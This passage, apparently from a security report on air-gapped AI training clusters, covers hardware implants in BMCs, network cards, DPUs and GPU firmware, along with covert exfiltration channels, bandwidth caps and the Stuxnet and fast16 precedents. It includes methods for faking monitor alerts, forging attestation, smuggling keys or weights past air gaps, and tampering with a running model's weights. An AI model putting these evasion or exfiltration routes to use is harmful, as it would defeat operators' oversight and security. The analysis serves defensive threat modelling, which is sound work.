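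A training cluster may also be more uniform than the networks in the survey. If an operator buys thousands of identical servers and keeps them on the same firmware, a flaw in one server's BMC is likely to be in all the others.

### The management network behind an air gap

An air gap removes the easiest way in, because an attacker on the internet can no longer exploit flaws such as CVE-2024-54085 directly. But administrators still manage thousands of BMCs over an internal network. An implant that arrives in one server can use the same network to look for vulnerable BMCs in others.

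Operators usually keep the management network separate from the one that carries training data, but every BMC connects to both its server and the management network. On many servers, software with administrator rights can send commands to the BMC without a password. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, which advertised Moore's talk, describes an attacker who moves from a compromised server through its BMC into the management network, and from there to the rest of the fleet. Malicious software that crossed the air gap with an update could try the same route if it ran with sufficient rights.

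An attacker can also reach the BMC through other components in the server. Network cards, power supplies and GPU boards share a management bus with the BMC, which queries each of them for identifying information. Moore found that nothing on this bus authenticates the parts, and that errors in handling their replies can expose the BMC to attack. A counterfeit replacement part might therefore compromise a BMC that was uncompromised when delivered.

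The number of servers at risk depends heavily on how the operator divides the management network. Suppose that 50 of 59,000 servers arrive with an implant, as in the earlier sampling example, and that every BMC has a flaw the implant can use. On an undivided network, all 59,000 servers are within reach. If the operator divides the network into 118 segments of 500 servers and places the machines at random, the chance that a given segment contains at least one implant is about

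1 − (1 − 1/118)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.35

The implants would then reach about 41 segments, or roughly 20,000 servers. If each BMC had its own segment, the number of servers reached would stay at 50.

Spreading would also make the implant easier to find. If 20,000 servers had it, an inspector who examined 500 at random would almost certainly find it, provided the inspection could recognise it. An attacker who mainly wanted to stay hidden might therefore not spread the implant to other servers, while one who wanted to disable the whole site at once would have more reason to do so.

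Moore recommends giving each BMC its own network segment where possible, disabling the channel through which a server can command its BMC, and using a dedicated network port for the BMC. Many servers let the BMC share a port with the main system, which can put the BMC on a network whose access rules the operator wrote only for the server. Kerner adds that after a configuration reset, a BMC on a shared port can obtain an address on whatever network the port is connected to. An operator who designs a separate management network could therefore still have some BMCs outside it.

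The Foundation for American Innovation advises operators to treat the management network as "Tier-0", the category for systems that control everything else, and to restrict access to it and monitor it. Separate segments limit contact between BMCs, but the administrators' management servers must still reach all of them, so a compromise of those servers could spread across the site.

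## Network cards, DPUs and GPU firmware as implant hosts

A BMC reaches a training job indirectly, through the software that the server boots. Network cards and GPUs handle the training data, gradients and weights directly, so an implant in one of them would have more direct access to the model. However, it would have to find the numbers worth changing in a very large flow of data.

### What a network card carries

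During training, network cards carry batches of tokens from storage, gradients between accelerators and checkpoints back to storage. When a model is too large for one chip, the software often divides the weights among accelerators and sends pieces across the network as needed, so the cards may carry weights too. Nvidia (2026) rates the BlueField-3 SuperNIC, a card for linking GPU servers, at up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. At that rate, one card would move about 4.3 petabytes in a day.

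An implant could delay, drop or alter this traffic. The effect of altering gradients depends on when it happens. Many clusters average gradients in a ring, where each accelerator adds its own gradient to a running total and passes the total on. The finished totals then travel round the ring again so that every accelerator has them. If a card adds an error to a running total on the first circuit, the error enters the average and affects every copy of the weights equally. If it alters a finished total on the second circuit, only accelerators further along the ring receive the error, and the copies of the weights start to differ.

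Ordinary transmission checks would not catch an implant in the sending network card that alters data. Network protocols attach a checksum to each packet to reveal accidental damage, but the card computes it, so the implant could alter the data first and still send a matching checksum. Encryption has the same weakness if the card does the encrypting. Software on the server could protect the data before the card receives it, but this would be somewhat slower.

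Gradients cross the card as long runs of unlabelled numbers, so damaging some at random is easy but producing a chosen behaviour is much harder. The attacker would have to work out which weights the numbers belong to, how the training software arranges them and roughly what the model has learned so far. Without a connection to the cluster, they would have to do most of that work before the card shipped. An attacker trying to steal data would also need another way to get it out, because the card's cables lead only to other machines inside the air gap.

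### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

A malicious network card may also be able to reach data that nobody sent through it. On a server without further protection, direct memory access (DMA) can let the card reach all of the memory, including the operating system's code. Eclypsium's *Direct Memory Access Attacks* (2020) describes such attacks on laptops, servers and cloud systems, and lists compromised network card firmware as one starting point. The attacks worked despite Secure Boot and Intel's Boot Guard, which check code as a machine starts, because DMA can change the code later, when it is already in memory.

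The main defence is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which sits between devices and the server's memory. To let a card receive data, the operating system sets aside an area of memory, called a buffer, and records it in a table for that card. Each time the card tries to read or write, the IOMMU looks up the address in the table. If an entry permits the operation, the IOMMU translates the address into a physical location and lets the request through; otherwise it blocks it. A card with 64 megabytes of buffers in a server with 2 terabytes of memory could therefore reach about 0.003% of that memory.

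This protection can be missing even on a server that has the hardware for it:

- The IOMMU may be off, in which case the card's requests go straight to memory. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, covers attacks that work only with the IOMMU disabled, which is the default in BIOS (boot firmware) settings.
- An operator may leave it on in a pass-through mode, which gives devices access to all of memory to avoid the cost of translating addresses. An audit that checked only whether the IOMMU was on would miss this.
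- Protection begins only once the boot firmware or operating system has set up the tables, so a card with malicious firmware may be able to act earlier in the start-up.
- Training servers often let network cards read and write GPU memory directly. If a card and a GPU share a switch chip, this traffic may never pass through the IOMMU. Sending it that way would slow training, so operators have a reason not to.

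Even a correctly configured IOMMU checks only where a card reads and writes. The operating system has to give the card access to the buffers that hold gradients so that it can send them, and an implant could alter the gradients there without making a forbidden request. The IOMMU therefore protects the rest of the server from a compromised card but does little to protect the training traffic.

### Nvidia's case for DPUs as guards

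A DPU gives an attacker more capabilities than an ordinary network card because it runs a full operating system. Nvidia's BlueField line is the prominent example in AI data centres. Nvidia promotes it for storage as well as networking, including direct transfers between storage and GPU memory.

According to Nvidia's *DPU Mode Installation*, BlueField DPUs ship in DPU mode, while BlueField SuperNICs ship in NIC mode, in which they behave much like ordinary network cards. In a cluster that kept these defaults, SuperNICs would probably carry the gradients, while DPUs handled storage and outside traffic. An implant in a DPU would then be better placed to alter training data and checkpoints than gradients.

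Nvidia sees the separate computer as a security advantage. Conventional security software runs on the server it protects, so an attacker who takes over the server can switch it off. In a post on security for AI data centres, Nvidia argues that a DPU avoids this problem because it runs its checks outside the server's operating system. The company offers three sets of tools for the purpose:

- DOCA Argus uses DMA to read selected parts of the server's memory. It works out which programs are running and compares their hashes, short numbers computed from a file's contents, with the expected ones.
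- DOCA Vault intercepts requests for files and permits or blocks each one according to which process made it and what it wants to do.
- DOCA Flow filters network traffic in the card's hardware.

All three should keep working after an attacker has taken control of the server. In an air-gapped cluster they could catch malicious software that arrived with an update, and Vault could stop an unauthorised program from reading a checkpoint. Lockwood, in *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, summarises the approach as "sniffing all file and network traffic" and inspecting host memory. Nvidia is also making DPUs hard to avoid by putting a BlueField-4 in every compute and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform.

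The argument assumes that the server can't take over the DPU, but a new BlueField is set to trust its host by default. Nvidia's installation guide tells the operator to disable the host's access to RShim, an interface through which the server can manage the card and load software onto it. If the operator skips this step, an attacker who controls the server may be able to replace the software meant to monitor the server. The same guide lists disabling Secure Boot as an optional step.

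Flaws can weaken the separation too. Cyber Security News reports that in July 2026 Nvidia disclosed a flaw in BlueField-3's Virtio-Net component, which provides virtual network devices to the server. Nvidia rated its severity 9.0 out of 10. In Nvidia's scenario, a virtual machine user could write data to unintended places in memory and potentially run code. This is most worrying for cloud companies that rent machines to strangers, but it also casts doubt on Nvidia's claim that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" policies enforced by BlueField.

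### The BlueField-3 bootkit

BlueField checks its own software in stages as it starts. Permanent code in the chip compares a public key with a hash that the manufacturer burned into fuses, and uses the key to check the first piece of software. Each piece then checks the next. Nvidia writes that there should be no way to interrupt or bypass this chain. Nvidia's *UEFI Secure Boot* describes a later stage that checks the signatures on boot loaders and key operating system files.

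Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael demonstrated a bypass of UEFI Secure Boot on the BlueField-3 in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a talk at the CanSecWest 2026 security conference. They used it to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that loads before the DPU's operating system. They then showed how to launch a DMA attack from the DPU against the server. They don't claim to have bypassed the earlier checks that depend on the fuses.

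The result makes tampering in transit more plausible. Someone who opened a crate of servers and altered the DPU software would want it to pass the start-up checks at its destination, and Secure Boot is partly meant to stop such software from running. But Lyakhov and Michael built their bootkit for research, and no attacker is publicly known to have used one on a DPU.

### Changing a running model from a DPU

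On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of what an attacker who controls a DPU could do to an AI model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Eclypsium, 2026) presents the work as a partnership with Nvidia and describes a compromise that could affect a model's reasoning undetected by traditional security controls.

Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reported for CNN that researchers had tampered with a model's weights while it was running on an Nvidia platform. In one test, the altered model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The researchers say the attack takes less than a minute and the user sees no sign of it.

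According to the version of the CNN article carried by Scripps News, the attacker generally needs to be on a network with access to a DPU or a BMC, and Moore's BMC flaws offer one way in. If certain security settings are also off, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The article doesn't name the settings, but the IOMMU is an obvious candidate, because an Nvidia spokesperson replied that strong memory access protections can block the attack.

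An air gap would keep an outsider from getting the necessary network access, but an attacker with an implant in the DPU would not need it. The operator's settings would then be the main remaining obstacle. These settings, like BMC firmware, are likely to be the same on every server, so a single mistake could expose the whole site to any altered DPUs in it.

The Nvidia spokesperson also said that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know. The technique is old. FitzPatrick, the hardware trainer who doubted Bloomberg's Supermicro story, reviewed the findings for CNN. He called the attacks "fundamentally the same" as other DMA attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, the other outside reviewer, described a fairly general attack path on modern infrastructure. The target,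 however, is new. "Hypothetical" seems a strange word for an attack that Eclypsium demonstrated on Nvidia's own platform, though it may be fair for the settings the attack requires.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *AI Infrastructure* advertises tools for finding firmware and supply chain risks in AI systems. It has also joined Inception, Nvidia's programme for startups (Eclypsium, 2025). CNN asked the two reviewers to review the findings. Their review makes the result more credible, but it is a weaker test than repeating the attack.

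The demonstration altered a deployed model, not a training run. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so a single change in memory affects every later answer until someone reloads the model. During training, the weights change at every step. Comparing the accelerators' copies of the weights could reveal a change to one of them. However, large training runs often divide the weights so that each part has only one master copy. This leaves no second copy to compare, and an error in the master copy would spread to every accelerator that used it.

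Making a precise change to a model would also be harder in a sealed cluster. Eclypsium's researchers could presumably study the model, change it and test the answers, but an implant's designer would have to choose the change before the training run produced the weights. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's suggestion that a small change could bias a model towards "selecting an unsafe dependency" when it writes code. This scenario involves a running model and isn't evidence that anyone has placed a backdoor during training.

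### When the guard is compromised

The separation that protects a DPU from the server also makes the DPU hard to inspect. Programs on the server can't normally examine its memory and may not detect that it is involved. Nvidia's DOCA SNAP software, for example, makes networked storage look like a local drive, so the server's operating system uses its standard drivers without any sign that the DPU is redirecting the requests. A compromised DPU could supply an altered training file, and every program on that server would read the same false version. Comparing the file's hash with one computed on another machine could expose the change, provided the comparison ran somewhere the DPU couldn't alter its result.

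Argus would be little help here because it watches the server from the DPU, and whoever controls the DPU could suppress its alerts or fake reassuring ones. Nobody has publicly demonstrated these deceptions on a training cluster, but the tools' design makes them possible.

The two defences that Nvidia recommends also conflict. Strict IOMMU settings would stop a DPU from reading the operating system's memory, but Argus has to read that memory to work. An operator who wanted both would have to give the DPU access to part of that memory. Making the access read-only would reduce the danger by preventing the DPU from rewriting the operating system, but an implant on the DPU could still read whatever Argus could.

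DPUs are probably worth using if an operator mainly fears malicious software on its servers. They look much worse if the main threat is an attacker who alters equipment before delivery. The operator would be giving one small computer from the same supply chain control of storage, network traffic and security monitoring, and would need some other way to check the DPU itself.

### GPU firmware

GPU firmware is closest to the computation, although it doesn't do the arithmetic. It runs on the small control processors that start the chip and manage its memory, clock speed and power. On recent Nvidia GPUs, one of these, the GPU System Processor, also does set-up and management work that the driver used to do on the server's main processor.

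Malicious firmware could probably disturb a training run in several ways, such as slowing the chip, hiding error reports or changing which memory a program reads. In the worst case it could switch off memory isolation and attestation, as the SL5 draft warns. The IOMMU would limit what the GPU could do to the server's main memory, but it would not prevent any of these attacks, because traffic between a GPU and its own memory never passes through it.

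The two main obstacles for an attacker would be signature checks and the limited speed of the GPU's control processors. Nvidia signs the firmware, and its GPUs check the signature before running the most sensitive parts. To get past this step, an attacker would need the signing key, a flaw in the check, or help from someone who can change the code before Nvidia signs it. Signature checks have failed on Supermicro's BMCs and the BlueField-3, so a passed check isn't conclusive, although neither case involved a GPU. The control processors are tiny compared with the rest of the chip, whose memory moves trillions of bytes per second, so firmware could examine only a small fraction of the numbers. Like firmware on a network card, it would also have to pick out the ones that mattered.

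The best-known recent attacks on Nvidia GPUs target memory, not firmware. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, which flips bits in the memory of an RTX A6000 workstation card. Two later attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, use bit flips to get from the GPU into the server. Schneier describes how GeForge, running on an RTX 3060 consumer card, gained full administrator control of the host machine. Large training accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which these cards don't have, so the results may not carry over. All three attacks start with a program running on the GPU, not an implant. GDDRHammer and GeForge work only if the operator has left the IOMMU off, but GPUHammer works either way because it changes only the GPU's own memory.

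As of late October 2026, no implant in a data-centre GPU appears to have been publicly confirmed, despite the Chinese authorities' suspicions about the H20. The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence of safety, because Nvidia's GPU firmware is closed and few outsiders could recognise a small malicious change in it.

Nvidia also offers confidential computing, which keeps data and models in protected areas of the main processor and GPU, out of reach of the server's operating system and administrators. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key server that releases a model's decryption keys only after attestation has verified the machine's state. Confidential computing should make an attack like Eclypsium's much harder, because a DPU that tried to access the protected memory would either get encrypted data or be blocked.

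Nvidia designed this arrangement mainly for companies that run finished models on hardware they don't fully trust. It does not cover attacks on availability, or the security of networks and storage outside the protected areas, so data that leaves those areas needs separate protection from a malicious network card. It also relies on the GPU to report its state accurately. An implant in ordinary firmware should change the measurements in that report, but an attacker who had compromised the GPU's root of trust could forge them and still receive the keys.

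## Getting stolen weights out of an isolated cluster

An implant that could read a model's weights, perhaps from a compromised network card or with keys obtained by forging an attestation report, would still have to get them out of the building. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

or 2 terabytes. Over an internet connection of one gigabit per second, the transfer would take about four and a half hours. An air gap removes that connection and leaves the attacker with much slower alternatives. Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, sent data from a disconnected computer by radio at 1,000 bits per second. At that speed the same model would take about 507 years.

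The table shows how long it takes to send items of different sizes at 1,000 bits per second and at two slower rates that researchers have also measured. The sizes of the RSA key (a long key used in signatures and secure connections) and the document come from Guri.

| | Size in bits | At 1,000 bit/s | At 100 bit/s | At 1 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 0.26 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
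| RSA key | 4,096 | 4.1 seconds | 41 seconds | 68 minutes |
| Short document | 40,000 | 40 seconds | 6.7 minutes | 11 hours |
| One-trillion-parameter model | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 507 years | 5,070 years | 507,000 years |

Compression would help only a little. Even with each weight stored in 4 bits, which would lower the model's quality somewhat, sending them all would take 127 years at the fastest rate. Using many transmitters could help more. If 59,000 servers could each send 1,000 bits per second without interfering with each other, they would send the whole model in about three days. But the attacker would need receivers within a few metres of every server, and identical servers would tend to transmit on the same frequencies and block each other's signals.

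Small secrets remain exposed, and some are worth nearly as much as the weights. The SL5 design uses encrypted drives for large transfers. A thief who had copied one would need only the key to read it, and an implant could send that key in a fraction of a second. A training method that fits in a couple of lines of code, or about 200 characters, is 1,600 bits and would take less than two seconds to send at Guri's top speed. According to a RAND report on protecting these methods, they are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's knowledge.

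### Covert channels in the laboratory

Guri's channel uses the computer's own memory as a transmitter. When a processor writes to memory, rapidly changing currents in the connecting wires give off weak radio waves. Guri's program alternated between heavy memory activity and pauses, and a nearby receiver turned the pattern back into ones and zeros. He measured the trade-off between speed and range on three desktop PCs:

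| Speed | Longest range tested successfully | Wrong bits at that range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bit/s | 3 metres | 2–4% |
| 200 bit/s | 4.5 metres | 3–4% |
| 100 bit/s | 7 metres | 0% |

At 5,000 bits per second and above, more than 5% of the bits were mostly wrong, and Guri judged those speeds less effective.

The channel would probably work less well from a training cluster than from the PCs Guri tested. Those PCs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, while an AI server has far more and uses it constantly during a training run. Guri found that the channel also worked from inside a virtual machine, but warned that a heavy workload on the same computer might interrupt it. Thousands of neighbouring servers would add radio noise. A state could use a better receiver than his, but would still have to get it close to the right rack.

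Researchers have used many other parts of a computer as transmitters. For sound, Guri lists processor and GPU fans, hard drives and power supplies. A BMC usually controls the fans, so an implant there might be able to send data with them without running code on the main processor. For light, he lists the indicator lamps on keyboards, routers and drives, and small changes in screen brightness. The attacker needs a microphone within earshot or a camera with a view of the lamps, and both are hard to arrange in a locked and very noisy machine room.

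*SmartAttack* (2025), which proposes a smartwatch as the receiver, also describes channels based on magnetic fields, vibration and heat. In the heat-based BitWhisper attack, one computer warms up and the temperature sensors in the computer beside it detect the change. This works in both directions, but the data only reaches the neighboring computer, which needs its own way to send it out.

Power lines are another possible route. A program can vary how much current the processors draw by changing how hard they work, and an attacker with a meter on the supply cable could in principle read a message from those changes. The meter could be outside the machine room, which is an advantage over a camera or microphone. However, a training run causes large power swings of its own, and if the meter measured many servers together, it would be hard to isolate the signal from one of them.

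Newer channels aren't necessarily faster. *SPECTER* (2026) describes sending data by switching the power to a USB port on and off, which an attached phone registers as charging starting or stopping. The reported speed was 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second with phones and up to 1 bit per second with selected other devices. Sending a 256-bit key to a phone would take 17 to 21 minutes. The method failed with some combinations of equipment, and it can trigger visible notifications. It also requires somebody to plug in a device, which a guarded cluster should prevent.

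Radio can also carry instructions inwards. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) shows that some embedded devices (small computers built into other equipment) can receive radio commands even though they contain no radio. The attacker's code has to be running on the device already, as it would be with an implant. An attacker could use such a link to tell an implant which file to look for or when to transmit, though sabotage can work without any communication.

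### Shielding

Metal shielding is effective against radio channels. Guri reports that a copper enclosure 1 millimetre thick blocked his signal. The SL5 draft's 100-decibel racks would have an even clearer effect, because they are built to block a range that includes the main memory frequencies he discusses, 1.6 to 4.8 gigahertz. Half a metre from the computer, his signal averaged 38 decibels above the background noise, or about 6,300 times stronger. Behind 100 decibels of shielding, it would be 62 decibels below the noise, or about 1.6 million times weaker.

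That calculation assumes the rack is closed and has no gaps. Power cables, cooling pipes and network connections must enter a shielded space, and each opening can leak if the builders finish it badly. Thiergart and colleagues require these openings to preserve the enclosure's shielding, but their draft does not settle whether racks need the full shielding specification or a reduced one. Slowly changing magnetic fields also pass through thin copper much more easily than radio waves do.

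The draft's other measures address the remaining channels. Red Zones have soundproofed walls and no windows, except where safety codes require them. The draft bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices there, so an employee couldn't legitimately bring in a phone or smartwatch to act as a receiver. The filtered power makes it harder for outsiders to infer activity from the supply lines. Nevo also counts leaked emissions among the attack routes AI companies need to address.

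Monitoring is a weaker defence. In Guri's experiments, software that monitors memory for suspicious activity produced many false alarms because hundreds of ordinary processes use memory all the time. An implant with enough control over the server could also switch the software off. Radio receivers around the room would be independent of the server, but Guri expects many false alarms from them too.

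### Implants with their own radio

An attacker who can add hardware can use a radio transmitter instead of relying on accidental emissions. Leaked NSA documents describe implants with built-in radios, which can send data without using the target's network. The location trackers that US authorities reportedly hid in AI server shipments presumably also used radio to report their positions.

A purpose-built transmitter could send 2 terabytes in 185 days at 1 megabit per second, or in less than two days at 100 megabits per second, which ordinary Wi-Fi equipment can reach over short distances. No published case shows anyone stealing a model this way, but slow transmission isn't a reason to rule it out.

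A radio needs a chip, an antenna and a power supply, so it gives inspectors more to find than altered firmware does. A transmission lasting days would also give radio monitoring many chances to detect it. With 100 decibels of shielding around the rack, a 100-milliwatt transmitter inside would leak only about 10 trillionths of a watt. A sensitive receiver close to the rack might still pick up a slow signal at that power, so shielding would protect the weights better than a key, which is short enough to send slowly.

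### People and storage devices

An insider with a storage device can carry out far more data than any of the covert channels above. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes, and copying that much at 1 gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes. The Foundation for American Innovation includes both sophisticated insiders and states in its threat model for AI data centres.

An insider working with an implant could get around controls that would stop either alone. An employee may have access to the machine room but not permission to read the weights. An implant may be able to read them and hide the copying from the logs, but it cannot carry the copy out of the building.

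The employee may not know they are carrying data out. Guri describes malware that reaches an isolated network on an infected USB drive, gathers data and leaves on the same drive when someone unplugs it. Unlike most of the laboratory channels, this route has been used in real attacks. Guri counts more than 25 reported malware families that targeted highly secured or isolated networks. The cases he explains involve USB drives, and include Stuxnet and Agent.BTZ, which reportedly infected classified US military networks. In August 2023 Kaspersky attributed another family, which also spread by USB drive, to the espionage group APT31.

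Broken equipment could also carry data out. A failed drive that goes back to its manufacturer may still contain the data it held in the cluster. A malicious drive controller could keep a hidden copy of some data and then report a fault so that the operator sends the drive away. An operator can prevent this by destroying failed drives on site, but would lose warranty replacements and the chance to have the manufacturer investigate the fault.

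Thiergart and colleagues rely mainly on controlling people. Besides the two-person rule for Red Zones, they let only staff with the highest of five clearance levels enter without an escort. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two authorised people. These rules make it harder for one person to act alone, but a state with years to prepare could recruit two people. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

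### The bandwidth cap

Most defences against theft depend on somebody noticing it. The SL5 limit on outbound data does not. If hardware at the boundary passes at most R bits per second, then after t seconds an attacker can have sent no more than

R × t

bits through it, however well the attacker has disguised them. Thiergart and colleagues describe the cap as preventing theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected".

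Suppose an operator wants the theft of a 2-terabyte model to take at least ten years. The cap would have to be

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 3.16 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 51,000 bits per second

which is about 6 kilobytes, or two pages of plain text, every second. An attacker who compressed the weights to 4 bits each would need only two and a half years, so the operator should base the limit on the smallest useful copy. In practice legitimate traffic would take up part of the allowance, and the theft would take longer.

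Anthropic has already adopted upload limits to prevent theft of weights, according to Rinberg's post on the forum LessWrong summarising a joint paper.

Thiergart and colleagues say the cap works only if the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that otherwise the operator needs different controls. A heavily used model could fail to meet this condition. An enclave that sent out a million tokens per second, at about 4 bytes of text each, would send as much data as the whole 2-terabyte model in about six days. A cap high enough to allow that traffic would do little to stop theft.

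The draft suggests several ways to reduce the traffic. Operators could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, or move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. The protected model could also send out only plans for experiments, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. The permitted outputs could still be valuable because a rival might train its own model on them, so Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the assets to protect.

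The cap has no effect on data that doesn't pass through it, such as data sent by radio or carried out on a drive. The hardware that enforces the cap also comes through a supply chain, and an implant in that hardware could let out more data than the operator intended. Putting two limiters from different suppliers in series, as the draft requires for encryption devices between sites, would make this attack harder.

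### Information inside a released model

Some models leave the cluster because their developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download them, so an attacker could retrieve information hidden in the weights without breaching the air gap.

Published weights already contain information that their developers probably didn't mean to include. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that he could tell from a model's weights which type of GPU had created them (Unemployment Labs, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*). Six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China.

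The method uses the few initial weight values that training doesn't overwrite. Before training, software fills the weights with random-looking values, which it computes from a starting number called a seed. The GPU divides this job among its processor cores, so the number of cores affects where each value ends up. Blackwell's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Some of the initial values survive because their weights belong to symbols that never appeared in the training data, according to the Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026).

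DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values. He expected the best accidental match in a search of that size to reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations). The strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

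He then tried to recreate the values on real chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit, but an older H100 did not. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 matched all 57,344 surviving values, but the B300 failed.

This is strong evidence about which type of chip created the starting weights, but not about which chips did the training, where they were or who owned them. An AMD chip in an unusual configuration could produce a similar pattern. Unemployment Labs has ruled this out only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but considers it very unlikely for the other models. By mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese account, reports that DePue said the results had been verified by senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he did not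 name.

The fingerprint is an accident of how the software works, and nobody chose what it would reveal. It also contains very little information. Picking out one of 6 trillion combinations amounts to about

log₂(6 × 10¹²) ≈ 42 bits

which is a sixth of a 256-bit key. Even an implant that could choose the seed would have room for only a tiny message in each model, because the receiver must find the seed by searching.

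To create a channel deliberately, an implant would have to write chosen data into the finished weights, for example in the least significant bits, where changes have almost no effect on the model's answers. If it controlled one such bit in every million weights, a trillion-parameter model could hold a million bits of this data, enough for about 3,900 keys. DePue's finding doesn't show that anyone has done this.

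The implant would also have to write the data late enough that later processing doesn't erase it. Further training would change the weights, and developers often convert a model to a less precise number format before release, which discards the least significant bits. An attacker could repeat the message across many weights to help it survive light rounding, but would have to guess how the developer would process the file. A developer could counter this by replacing the least significant bits with random ones before publication, on a computer from a different supplier than the cluster's.

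## Sabotage that needs no outgoing connection

The argument that an air gap leaves implants useful for sabotage but not for theft has three premises:

1. Theft succeeds only if the stolen data leaves the cluster.
2. Sabotage can succeed entirely inside the cluster.
3. An implant that is in place when the operator closes the exits can still carry out sabotage afterwards.

Theft requires data to leave the cluster, almost by definition, because the thief must receive a copy, though small secrets such as keys may still get out through a covert channel.

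The premise about sabotage is also plausible. A state that wants its rival's model to be late or weak succeeds if the training run goes wrong, even if no one reports back. A backdoor helps the attacker only once people use the model, but the operator makes that happen by deploying it.

The premise about implants already in place is the weakest, because "can still" can mean anything from near certainty to a remote chance. Two pieces of malware, Stuxnet and fast16, give some idea of what sabotage without outside control requires.

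### Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where Siemens industrial controllers ran thousands of centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses two versions of Stuxnet. The earlier one closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The later one, which researchers discovered in 2010, changed their rotor speed.

The attackers got in through people authorised to enter the plant. Engineers program these controllers from ordinary laptops, and contractors carried laptops and USB sticks inside. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the early version spread only through infected project files for Step 7, the Siemens programming software. The later version could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. Langner suspects that by then the attackers could no longer infect authorised staff's machines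 directly.

Once inside, the malware checked for its target. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, lists the checks: two Siemens controller models, motor drives from two particular manufacturers, and drive frequencies between 807 and 1,210 hertz. The payload, the part of the malware that does the damage, activated only if everything matched. The pressure attack also required a rare combination of conditions in the plant.

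Stuxnet could act without instructions. The security company Symantec found that the early version did not let the attackers control it in detail. It could download new code, and infected computers could pass that code on to others with no internet access. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider cut off the attackers' servers, and from then on, according to Langner, Stuxnet was on its own.

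The two versions hid their effects differently. During the pressure attack, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop, so the control room's screens and alarms showed nothing wrong. It also blocked operators from changing the valves while the attack lasted. The rotor attack suspended the normal control program, which left the last normal speeds in the controller's memory for any monitoring software to read.

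Langner thinks the attackers deliberately limited the damage so that rotors would wear out early and Iran's engineers would blame their unreliable centrifuges. He estimates that well over half of the development cost went into concealment. But McDonald and colleagues write that the valve attack would have caused serious damage to the whole enrichment system. Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the problems that international inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had other causes. There is therefore good evidence of what Stuxnet was designed to do, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

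To design the malware, the attackers needed detailed knowledge of how the plant arranged its centrifuges, valves and pressure sensors, and of the system Iran had improvised to keep the plant running when centrifuges failed. Langner argues that they must also have tested the malware on a working copy of the centrifuge system with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave differently.

Even so, almost any change to the plant's configuration could have made the pressure attack useless. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each group, which would have had that effect.

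Stuxnet is evidence that sabotage can succeed without an outgoing connection. It is weaker evidence about implants that arrive with the equipment, because its makers delivered it after the Natanz plant was designed and could revise it for several years. They also got some information from infected computers outside the plant, which reported their addresses and basic settings to the attackers' servers, and from the inspectors' reports, which gave an outside view of the plant.

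### fast16

A training run is a calculation rather than a physical process like the one at Natanz, so in that respect the malware described in SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) is a closer precedent. The malware, whose main components date from 2005, altered engineering software to make it produce wrong results. Its name appears in a leaked list of other hackers' tools that NSA operators might encounter. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it almost certainly state-sponsored, probably American, and used against Iran, but this attribution is a judgement rather than proof.

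fast16 installed a driver that intercepted programs as Windows read them from disk. The driver searched their code for particular patterns, using 101 rules, and changed matching programs in memory. One inserted block of code rescaled numbers in the middle of a calculation.

SentinelLABS could not identify all the targeted programs but named three candidates, including LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. Symantec's *Fast16* later confirmed LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, as targets. Symantec concluded that the malware targeted simulations of nuclear detonations, because it interfered only when the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and reaches 30 only under the shock of an implosion.

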